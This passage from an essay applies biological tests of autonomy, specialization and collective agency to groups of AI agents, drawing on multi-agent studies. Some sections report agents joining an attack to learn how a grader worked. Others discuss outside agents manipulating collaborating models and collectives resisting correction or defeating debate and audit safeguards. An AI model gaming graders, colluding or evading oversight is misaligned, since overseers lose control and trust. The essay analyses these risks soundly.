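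Separate teams also benefit from chance. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N attempts is the average plus the standard deviation times a factor that grows slowly with N. It is about 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. In a task on classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. For 100 agents in total, this predicts:

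- 100 agents alone: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The predicted gain was about 13%, and the measured gain was 17%. A single team of 100 has only one attempt, so it gets no benefit from chance.

Wang and colleagues also tried teams in which one agent assigned the work. On three tasks, these teams did worse than both the teams without a manager and the same number of agents working alone. But the managed workers could not contact one another, so the experiment added a manager and removed the forum at the same time, and the worse results may not be due to control from above. A queen bee's pheromone, by contrast, affects workers that still touch and feed each other. A fairer test of regulation would keep the forum and add an agent that could adjust how the others use it.

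An earlier paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organization, using the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, teams with a manager scored 81% higher than single agents, and teams whose members talked directly to each other 75% higher. On planning tasks in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than single agents.

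Their example from Minecraft shows why. A single agent can craft a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A managed team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents and spent much of its budget on messages. Only the crafting was real work. Financial research, by contrast, has parts that agents can do at the same time, such as reading different kinds of documents.

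Kim and colleagues also estimate that errors led to 17.2 times as much extra work in teams without communication as in single agents, but only 4.4 times as much in teams with a manager, who could check results before combining them. The difference in failure rates was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

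### Specialization, dependence and control

The only specialization we know of in the mathematics effort came from people giving groups different statements to prove. Lu and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook differed mainly in how much they took part, which is not the same as doing different work. Specialization can also appear where it serves no purpose. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* reports an informal test with 50 agents in which four spent 11 minutes choosing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal.

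According to *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026), roles in agent collectives depend on prompts, memory, tools and permissions, rather than the trust, identity and employment that sustain roles among people. An operator can therefore give an agent a new role by changing its instructions, whereas a heterocyst, the nitrogen-fixing cell of a *Nostoc* filament, cannot go back to dividing.

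Neither collective meets the requirement of mutual dependence. The agents working on Navier–Stokes used the Euler result, but the agents that found it needed nothing in return. The exchange affected the proof, but whether the agents kept running depended on OpenAI. An agent on Moltbook can keep running indefinitely without replies, and most posts there get none, so even help with a task must have been rare.

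Control was much stronger in the mathematics effort, but its most visible part came from people. When the Euler result appeared, OpenAI's staff changed what thousands of agents were working on, and could do so without disturbing the mathematics. This arrangement meets most of Bich and colleagues' conditions for a regulator, but not the condition that the system produce its own regulator, which also excludes the household thermostat. On Moltbook, the feed and notifications may steer attention, but the platform supplies them, and Lu and colleagues do not identify anything that detects a failing discussion and revives it.

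The trained agents worked together far more effectively than those on Moltbook, but they were no closer to maintaining their own collective. Training may not explain most of the difference in effectiveness. Wang and colleagues' agents shared useful findings through a plain forum, although the experiment included no training for those teams, so much of the difference may come from having a common task with a clear score. Running the same task with two versions of a model, only one of which had trained among other agents, would help separate the effect of training from that of the task.

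### Does training play the part of selection on colonies?

Training agents to succeed as a group resembles natural selection on honey bee colonies. Worker bees usually have no offspring, but the genes behind their cooperation are passed on through the queen's. A run of an agent also leaves no descendants, but if its group does well, training makes the model more likely to behave that way, and later agents running on that model inherit the change.

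Whether this favours cooperation depends on how training rewards the members of a group. Suppose that answering a question costs an agent 1 point and gives each of its nine teammates 0.5 points. The group gains 9 × 0.5 − 1 = 3.5 points. Training will make agents more likely to answer if each is rewarded for the group's total, but less likely if each is rewarded for its own score, just as selection among the workers in a colony can favour those that lay eggs. Brown mentions shared objectives, which suggests that the group's success counts, but we can't tell from this how OpenAI divides the reward.

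Selection on colonies favours whatever helps them survive and reproduce, such as storing food and replacing a lost queen. Even when agents share a reward, training favours whatever helps the group complete its task, after which the group has no further use. Training can therefore produce excellent teamwork without any tendency to maintain the team. In this respect it is more like selective breeding. A beekeeper who breeds from the gentlest hives gets gentler bees, whether or not gentleness helps them survive.

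The groups do not reproduce either, so they cannot pass on their differences as colonies do. Groups of agents that run on the same model differ mostly because of their tasks and chance, and training changes the model they share instead of producing descendants of the best group. Wang and colleagues' method chooses between groups by keeping the best of ten teams, but later teams inherit nothing from the winner. OpenAI came a little closer to inheritance when it passed insights between groups of mathematical agents, though again people decided to do this.

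Selection has also led honey bee workers to police one another, because their genetic interests differ. Agents that run the same model and share a reward have little to gain by cheating one another, so training them together gives them little reason to develop policing. *Volvox* similarly avoids conflict among its cells by starting each sphere from a single cell.

This protection ends when agents from elsewhere join. Understanding AI asks whether outside agents could trick models trained for collaboration into working against their users. Outside agents would have many opportunities to try this on a site like Moltbook, where many accounts seem to be coordinated. Cape honey bee workers exploit cooperation in northern honey bee colonies in much the same way.

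## What the biological requirements would mean for AI agents

A honey bee maintains herself by digesting food, repairing her tissues and building the structures that keep her alive, so a colony at least has the right kind of members for second-order autonomy. An AI agent does none of this. Engineers trained the model it runs on, a company owns and repairs the computers, and people usually decide when a run starts and how long it may last. If agents are not autonomous, a collective of them cannot have second-order autonomy, however well they work together.

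### The case against autonomous software

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that programs lack what Montévil and Mossio call closure. In his view, an organism's most basic goal, to keep existing, comes from making and maintaining itself. A program gets its instructions, its objective and its computing environment from people. Jaeger thinks this holds even for language models, because someone chose the task of completing text.

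He also argues from the way computers are built. In a cell, genes specify the enzymes that read and copy the genes, and those enzymes fold into working shapes only in conditions that the whole cell maintains. It is as if a program also built the computer it ran on. Engineers, by contrast, separated software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A program's computations normally do nothing to maintain the chip.

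*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about language models by applying three conditions. An agent must produce itself and separate itself from its surroundings, its own needs must determine what is good or bad for it, and it must be the source of its interactions with the environment. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Its metabolism makes its parts and its membrane, sugar is good for it because that metabolism needs sugar, and it controls its own swimming. A language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. It is not the product of its own activity, and that activity does not directly affect it, since a trained model keeps no trace of the text it has processed.

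Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Developers give AI agents similar aids, such as memory files, written plans and tools. These aids extend what an agent can do but don't change the model or the computers it runs on.

An agent's need for electricity does not count against its autonomy, any more than an organism's need for food does. *A Matter of Time* (2026) stresses that an autonomous system stays open to matter and energy, and that closure concerns only the constraints that channel them. But an agent also depends on chips and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which it does not make. These are constraints, because they channel a run and come out of it unchanged.

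Some recent work uses a weaker requirement. *OpenLife* (2026) defines life-like autonomy as acting in a way that contributes, through the agent's own activity, to its continued existence. An agent that backs up its notes or earns money to pay for its computing time could meet this definition. So could a robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger, even though the robot, its battery and the charger all come from a factory. Contributing to its own upkeep brings an agent closer to closure but still leaves it well short.

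A better reply is that developers now train models on text that models wrote. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how a model can criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a large model to generate about 800,000 chains of reasoning and trained smaller models on them. In such cases a model's activity shapes the weights of later models. However, people choose what to generate, what to keep and when to train, and the result is a new model. This looks more like reproduction with a lot of help than like self-maintenance.

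One could also treat the question as a matter of degree. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) maps systems along several dimensions, such as information processing and metabolic autonomy, instead of seeking a single definition of life or cognition. On such a map, a group of AI agents would rank high on information processing and close to zero on metabolic autonomy. This description is more informative than a flat "no", but it does not contradict Jaeger's claim about self-maintenance.

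### Could the agents be parts of something autonomous?

The objection shows that today's agents cannot form a second-order autonomous system, but a collective of agents could still in principle be autonomous at first order, as a cell is, with the agents as its components. A cell is autonomous even though the enzymes and ribosomes that make it up are not.

In a hypothetical remote station, robots mine ore, make chips and repair solar panels. AI agents run on these chips and direct the robots. No agent maintains itself, but the station's constraints would form a ring like the one in the imaginary cell of membrane, ribosomes and enzyme. Nothing like this exists, and a real version would need far more parts.

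Jaeger would probably not accept the station, since he holds that putting software into robots does not help if the software runs on a digital computer. His reason is that a program is cut off from the physical machine it runs on, but in the station the program's work would decide whether that machine survived. He also cites mathematical arguments, going back to the biologist Robert Rosen, that a simulation can never capture everything an organism might do. But the station's robots would make real chips, so it would not be a simulation.

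Jaeger concedes that programs can imitate self-production. Researchers have done this with grids of simulated cells that follow fixed rules, and with systems whose operations can rewrite the program's own rules. He adds that current AI systems do not work on these principles. His argument is therefore strong against today's agents but weaker against a collective that includes its own hardware.

Hardware might also count as external to a collective made only of software. Montévil and Mossio allow a closed set of constraints to depend on an outside constraint, as a cell might depend on a crevice in a rock. But some constraints within the group would still have to form a closed set, and the only candidates are things the agents themselves produce and need, such as notes, tools and rules. Experiments could partly settle whether these form a closed set, and each of the four requirements suggests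 one.

### Isolating a member

One can test for mutual dependence by cutting a member off from the others and checking whether this affects its ability to keep going. A lower score alone would not be enough. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents working alone often scored worse than teams did, but both ran for 12 hours.

It also matters whether the dependence between two kinds of member is mutual or one-way. Suppose, with invented figures, that some agents in a group do paid work that buys computing time, and others restore other agents' notes after a reset. Together, they run for 100 hours. A group of the same size with only earners stops after 20 hours because its members lose track of their jobs, and one with only restorers stops after 10 because it runs out of money, so the dependence is mutual. If the earners could have lasted 100 hours without the restorers, the dependence would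 run one way, as it largely does between the germ cells and body cells of *Volvox*. The groups are kept the same size so that none stops early simply because it has fewer agents.

The experimenter must first decide what counts as a member, because the same group could pass the test under one definition and fail under another. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, note that agents can fork into two versions, or give subtasks to copies of themselves and combine the results. They think an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role, just as a court needs a judge but not a particular person. If a member is a single run, it may be due to end within hours, so the group has little to maintain. If a member is a role together with its accumulated notes, it can outlast many runs, and losing the notes may end it even if the model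 is still available.

### Deleting what the agents made

To test for collectively made constraints, the experimenter lists everything that constrains the agents' work, including weights, budgets, shared files and rules, and records who made each item and who repairs it. The experimenter then deletes the agent-made items one at a time. An item counts as a collectively made constraint if the work suffers without it and the agents restore it. If the work does not suffer, the item was a by-product. If the operator has to restore it, the operator maintains that constraint, not the group.

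It is harder to tell who made a rule, because agents already know so much from training. Grinbaum notes that the July agents had learned words such as "veto" and "owner" from human text, although none had been part of a group that used them. An agent that stops when it reads HOLD may be following the group's rule, or it may be responding to the word's ordinary English meaning.

A marker with no meaning of its own would show whether a constraint comes from the group. Suppose one group has come to use "blue" to mean "stop" and another uses it to mean "go ahead". If newcomers to each group learn the local meaning and act on it, the constraint comes from the group. This seems feasible, since Grinbaum cites experiments in which language-model agents settled on shared conventions through local exchanges, without anyone imposing them.

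### Changing the regulator

A test of decoupled regulation should change only the regulator, not the workers or their messages. For example, 100 agents might write software while another agent decides how many of them should check the code for errors. The experimenter falsely tells this agent that errors have doubled. If 20 agents switch to checking and the other 80 go on writing, the regulator can vary without disrupting the work. If all 100 stop because each step was waiting for an instruction, the regulator was part of the work process and not decoupled from it.

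The experimenter can then slow down the writing while keeping the error rate the same. If the number of checkers still changes, the regulator may only be responding to the amount of work, just as the amount of ethyl oleate in a hive depends on the number of foragers. Finally, the experimenter removes the regulator. A group that produces its own regulation will appoint or build another regulator, while a group that relies on its operator will remain unregulated until the operator supplies one.

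### Planting a defector

Ratnieks and Visscher tested policing in honey bees by placing eggs from workers and queens side by side. A similar experiment with AI agents would add two newcomers to a group that behave alike, except that one shares its results and the other uses everyone's results without sharing its own. Cutting off both would show that the group is hostile to strangers, while cutting off only the one that does not share would show that the group can detect defection.

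The experimenter would then repeat this in a sealed environment with the operator's controls switched off, because a bee colony has to deal with misbehaving members itself, with no operator to ban them. A further trial could let the defector imitate a trusted member, as parasitic Cape bees imitate queens.

Some kinds of defection may arise among AI agents without being deliberately introduced. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues for the point that competitive pressure may lead individually rational AI agents to use up common resources rapidly.

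### What defection means among copies

When all the members are copies of one model, it is less clear what would count as a defector. Shared weights resemble the shared genes of a body's cells, which gain little by exploiting one another because eggs and sperm pass the same genes to the next generation. But this explanation depends on reproduction. A run of an agent normally leaves no descendants, so taking more than its share of computing time does not make it more common. Natural selection among runs therefore neither encourages nor discourages cheating, and identical weights alone do not explain cooperation.

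Conflict between copies comes from their tasks. Two copies that must pass separate tests on one shared machine have opposed interests, even if their weights are identical. A defector is a copy that advances its own task while harming the others' tasks or something they all rely on.

Suppose each copy can either limit its use of the machine or take as much as it can. If both hold back, each solves 3 problems. If both take all they can, the machine slows down and each solves 1. If only one holds back, it solves none and the other solves 4. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed always does better by taking more, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. But copies of one model in the same situation will usually make the same choice, so in practice the options are 3 problems each or 1 each. Jørgensen and colleagues note that agents dealing with copies of themselves may need a different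 notion of rationality. Copies that expect their choices to match could hold back without policing.

That protection is limited because different instructions and notes can lead two copies to interpret the same situation differently. Uniformity is also a weakness, because a message that persuades one copy to misbehave will probably work on many of the others.

Forking could also bring back competition for reproduction. If agents pass their notes to any copies they start, and some notes make agents more likely to start copies, those notes would spread through the group much as a mutation spreads through a tissue, even though the weights stay the same. A line of agents that doubled every hour would grow from one member to 1,024 in ten hours, if there were enough computing power, while a line that never forked would still have one.

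An agent that defects from the group may also be loyal to its operator. The July agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face withheld its help from the others and did what OpenAI would have wanted. A collective that was very good at suppressing defectors might have stopped that agent. Meeting the fourth requirement would make a group more like an organism, but could also make it harder for people to correct.

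### Predicting a group as if it were one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues leave self-maintenance out of their account. They count a group as a collective agent if one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a single rational agent with a goal. They make this precise by comparing a detailed causal model, in which every member makes its own decision, with a simpler one, in which a single decision-maker replaces the group.

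A rule τ translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and a rule ω does the same for interventions, which are changes that someone makes from outside. Write V for the outcomes in the detailed model and V* for those in the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

P(τ(V) after y) = P*(V* after ω(y)).

That is, changing something about the members and then summarizing their behaviour gives the same result as making the matching change to the single agent. The group counts as a collective agent with a certain goal if the single agent in the simple model always chooses rationally for that goal. Any behaviour is rational for someone who values every outcome equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues also define a non-trivial agent, which must behave differently in at least two situations.

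In one of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and share a payoff. They get 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. Each makes the best reply to the other's choice. If both choose 0, neither will switch, because switching alone would cut the payoff from 1 to 0. The pair can therefore settle on either 0 or 1. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick 1 twice, so the simple model makes the wrong prediction. The pair is therefore not a collective agent, even though its members want the same thing.

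The conclusion changes if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Choosing 0 then gives a payoff of 1 and choosing 1 gives 2, so both choose 1, as a single agent would.

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country set its pollution level by vote. They changed the citizens' preferences, predicted the new levels as if each country were one agent, and compared their errors with those of a baseline that assumed nothing had changed. Their errors were 88.6% smaller than the baseline's when each country took the median vote, but 9.3% larger when a random citizen decided. A voting system with payments for honest reporting did best, with errors 95.0% smaller, but this is less informative than the median-vote result. It was largely built in, because such a country maximizes the sum of its citizens' utilities, and that sum has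 the form of a single agent's utility.

This account suits AI agents in one respect, since researchers can change an agent's instructions and rerun it far more easily than they can change a citizen's preferences. But the models describe agents whose behaviour is already stable, and Jørgensen and colleagues say the models are less suited to agents that are still learning from one another.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

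In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg raised the possibility that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. They compared this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. According to MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they also suggest that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of culture and AI.

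Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already explained how inheritance might work. Children resemble their parents, and their AI devices could resemble their parents' devices if people copied the algorithms from the parents' devices to the children's. Such cultural practices could supply the inheritance that selection on human-AI combinations needs, even though neither partner evolved it.

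Families with one kind of assistant could have more children than families with another without meeting the criterion. Suppose they have 10% more in each generation, and children always inherit the kind their parents had. After ten generations, the first kind of family will be about 2.6 times as common relative to the second as it was at the start. But a useful medicine passed down in families could have the same effect, and nobody would call a family and its medicine one individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, on Rainey's later work, adds that the combined systems would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organization, so that selection acts on the combination.

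The biologists also use "autonomy" differently. According to a quotation in a release from the German science news service idw, many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy". This presumably refers to the ability to live and reproduce alone, which a body cell has lost. In the organizational sense, the cell is still autonomous because it maintains itself inside the body.

### Where the tests disagree

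The three tests can give different answers about the same system. A common design in machine learning, called actor-critic, combines a part that chooses actions (the actor) with a part that predicts how much reward each action will bring (the critic). Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple version, the two together are a collective agent that pursues the reward. The other two tests would reject the pair. The family with its inherited assistant could pass the evolutionary test, and the self-repairing station could pass the organizational one:

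| System | Causal test | Evolutionary test | Organizational test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and critic | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Family with an inherited assistant | Depends on whether one goal predicts their choices | Passes if selection acts on the combination | Fails |
| Self-repairing station that never reproduces | Depends on whether one goal predicts its behaviour | Fails | Passes if it also regulates itself |

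The actor and critic fail the organizational test because neither builds or repairs anything the other runs on. They fail the evolutionary test because the pair leaves no offspring. The family also fails the organizational test. Its assistant may control much of what the family does, but a company maintains the assistant, and the people would survive without it.

These disagreements reflect different purposes. The causal test is for predicting what a group will do next, the evolutionary test is for predicting how it will change over generations, and the organizational test is for determining what would happen if everyone outside stopped maintaining it. Passing one test does not imply passing another. Discussing Rainey and Hochberg's proposal, Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human-AI combination could be an evolutionary individual without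 being a cognitive one.

### Can a group pursue a goal that no member has?

Jørgensen and colleagues developed their account mainly because of the safety concern that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with abilities and goals that none of them has alone. This is possible even in a system as small as the actor and critic. The actor tries to get a high rating from the critic, and the critic tries to make accurate predictions, but neither tries to get the reward.

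Suppose, with invented figures, that action 1 leads to a state called "on" 80% of the time and action 0 leads to it 30% of the time. The reward arrives 90% of the time when the state is on and 20% of the time when it is off. An accurate critic gives these ratings:

- action 0: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41
- action 1: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the two reward rates, the ratings become 0.69 and 0.34, and the actor chooses action 0. The pair behaves like a single agent seeking reward, because its choice changes when the reward moves. But a standard method for finding incentives, applied to each part separately, suggests that neither has any incentive to influence the state. An auditor who checked only the parts would therefore miss the pair's reward-seeking behavior.

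The July attack is weaker evidence for such a goal. Most of the agents seem to have joined because each wanted to learn how the grader worked, so the members shared the group's aim. Grinbaum argues that the episode shows how a collective's own dynamics can shift the goals inside it, which qualifies the common view that AI systems do not set their own goals. Such shifts are also a serious risk, but an investigator has some chance of noticing them in what the agents write, whereas a goal that belongs only to the group might not appear in any agent's reasoning.

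This possibility matters for methods that use AI systems to check one another. In debate, for example, two systems argue opposite sides to help a judge find the truth. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that this safeguard could fail if the debaters in effect formed one agent with some other aim. The same worry applies to Evans and colleagues' proposal that AI systems with different values should audit each other within institutions, as branches of government do, because such checks work only while the auditor and the audited remain separate agents. The stakes could also grow. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence.

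Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of its members ever changes how it decides in response to changes elsewhere in the system. They present this as a first example of a result that can rule out a collective agent, and hope for a fuller theory. The result offers little reassurance about agents like those of July, which were useful to one another because they adapted.

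For now, researchers could look for group goals by experiment. They could vary something the group might be pursuing, keep each agent's instructions the same, and see whether the group's behaviour follows the change. Swapping the reward rates, for example, would reveal the group goal of the actor and critic.
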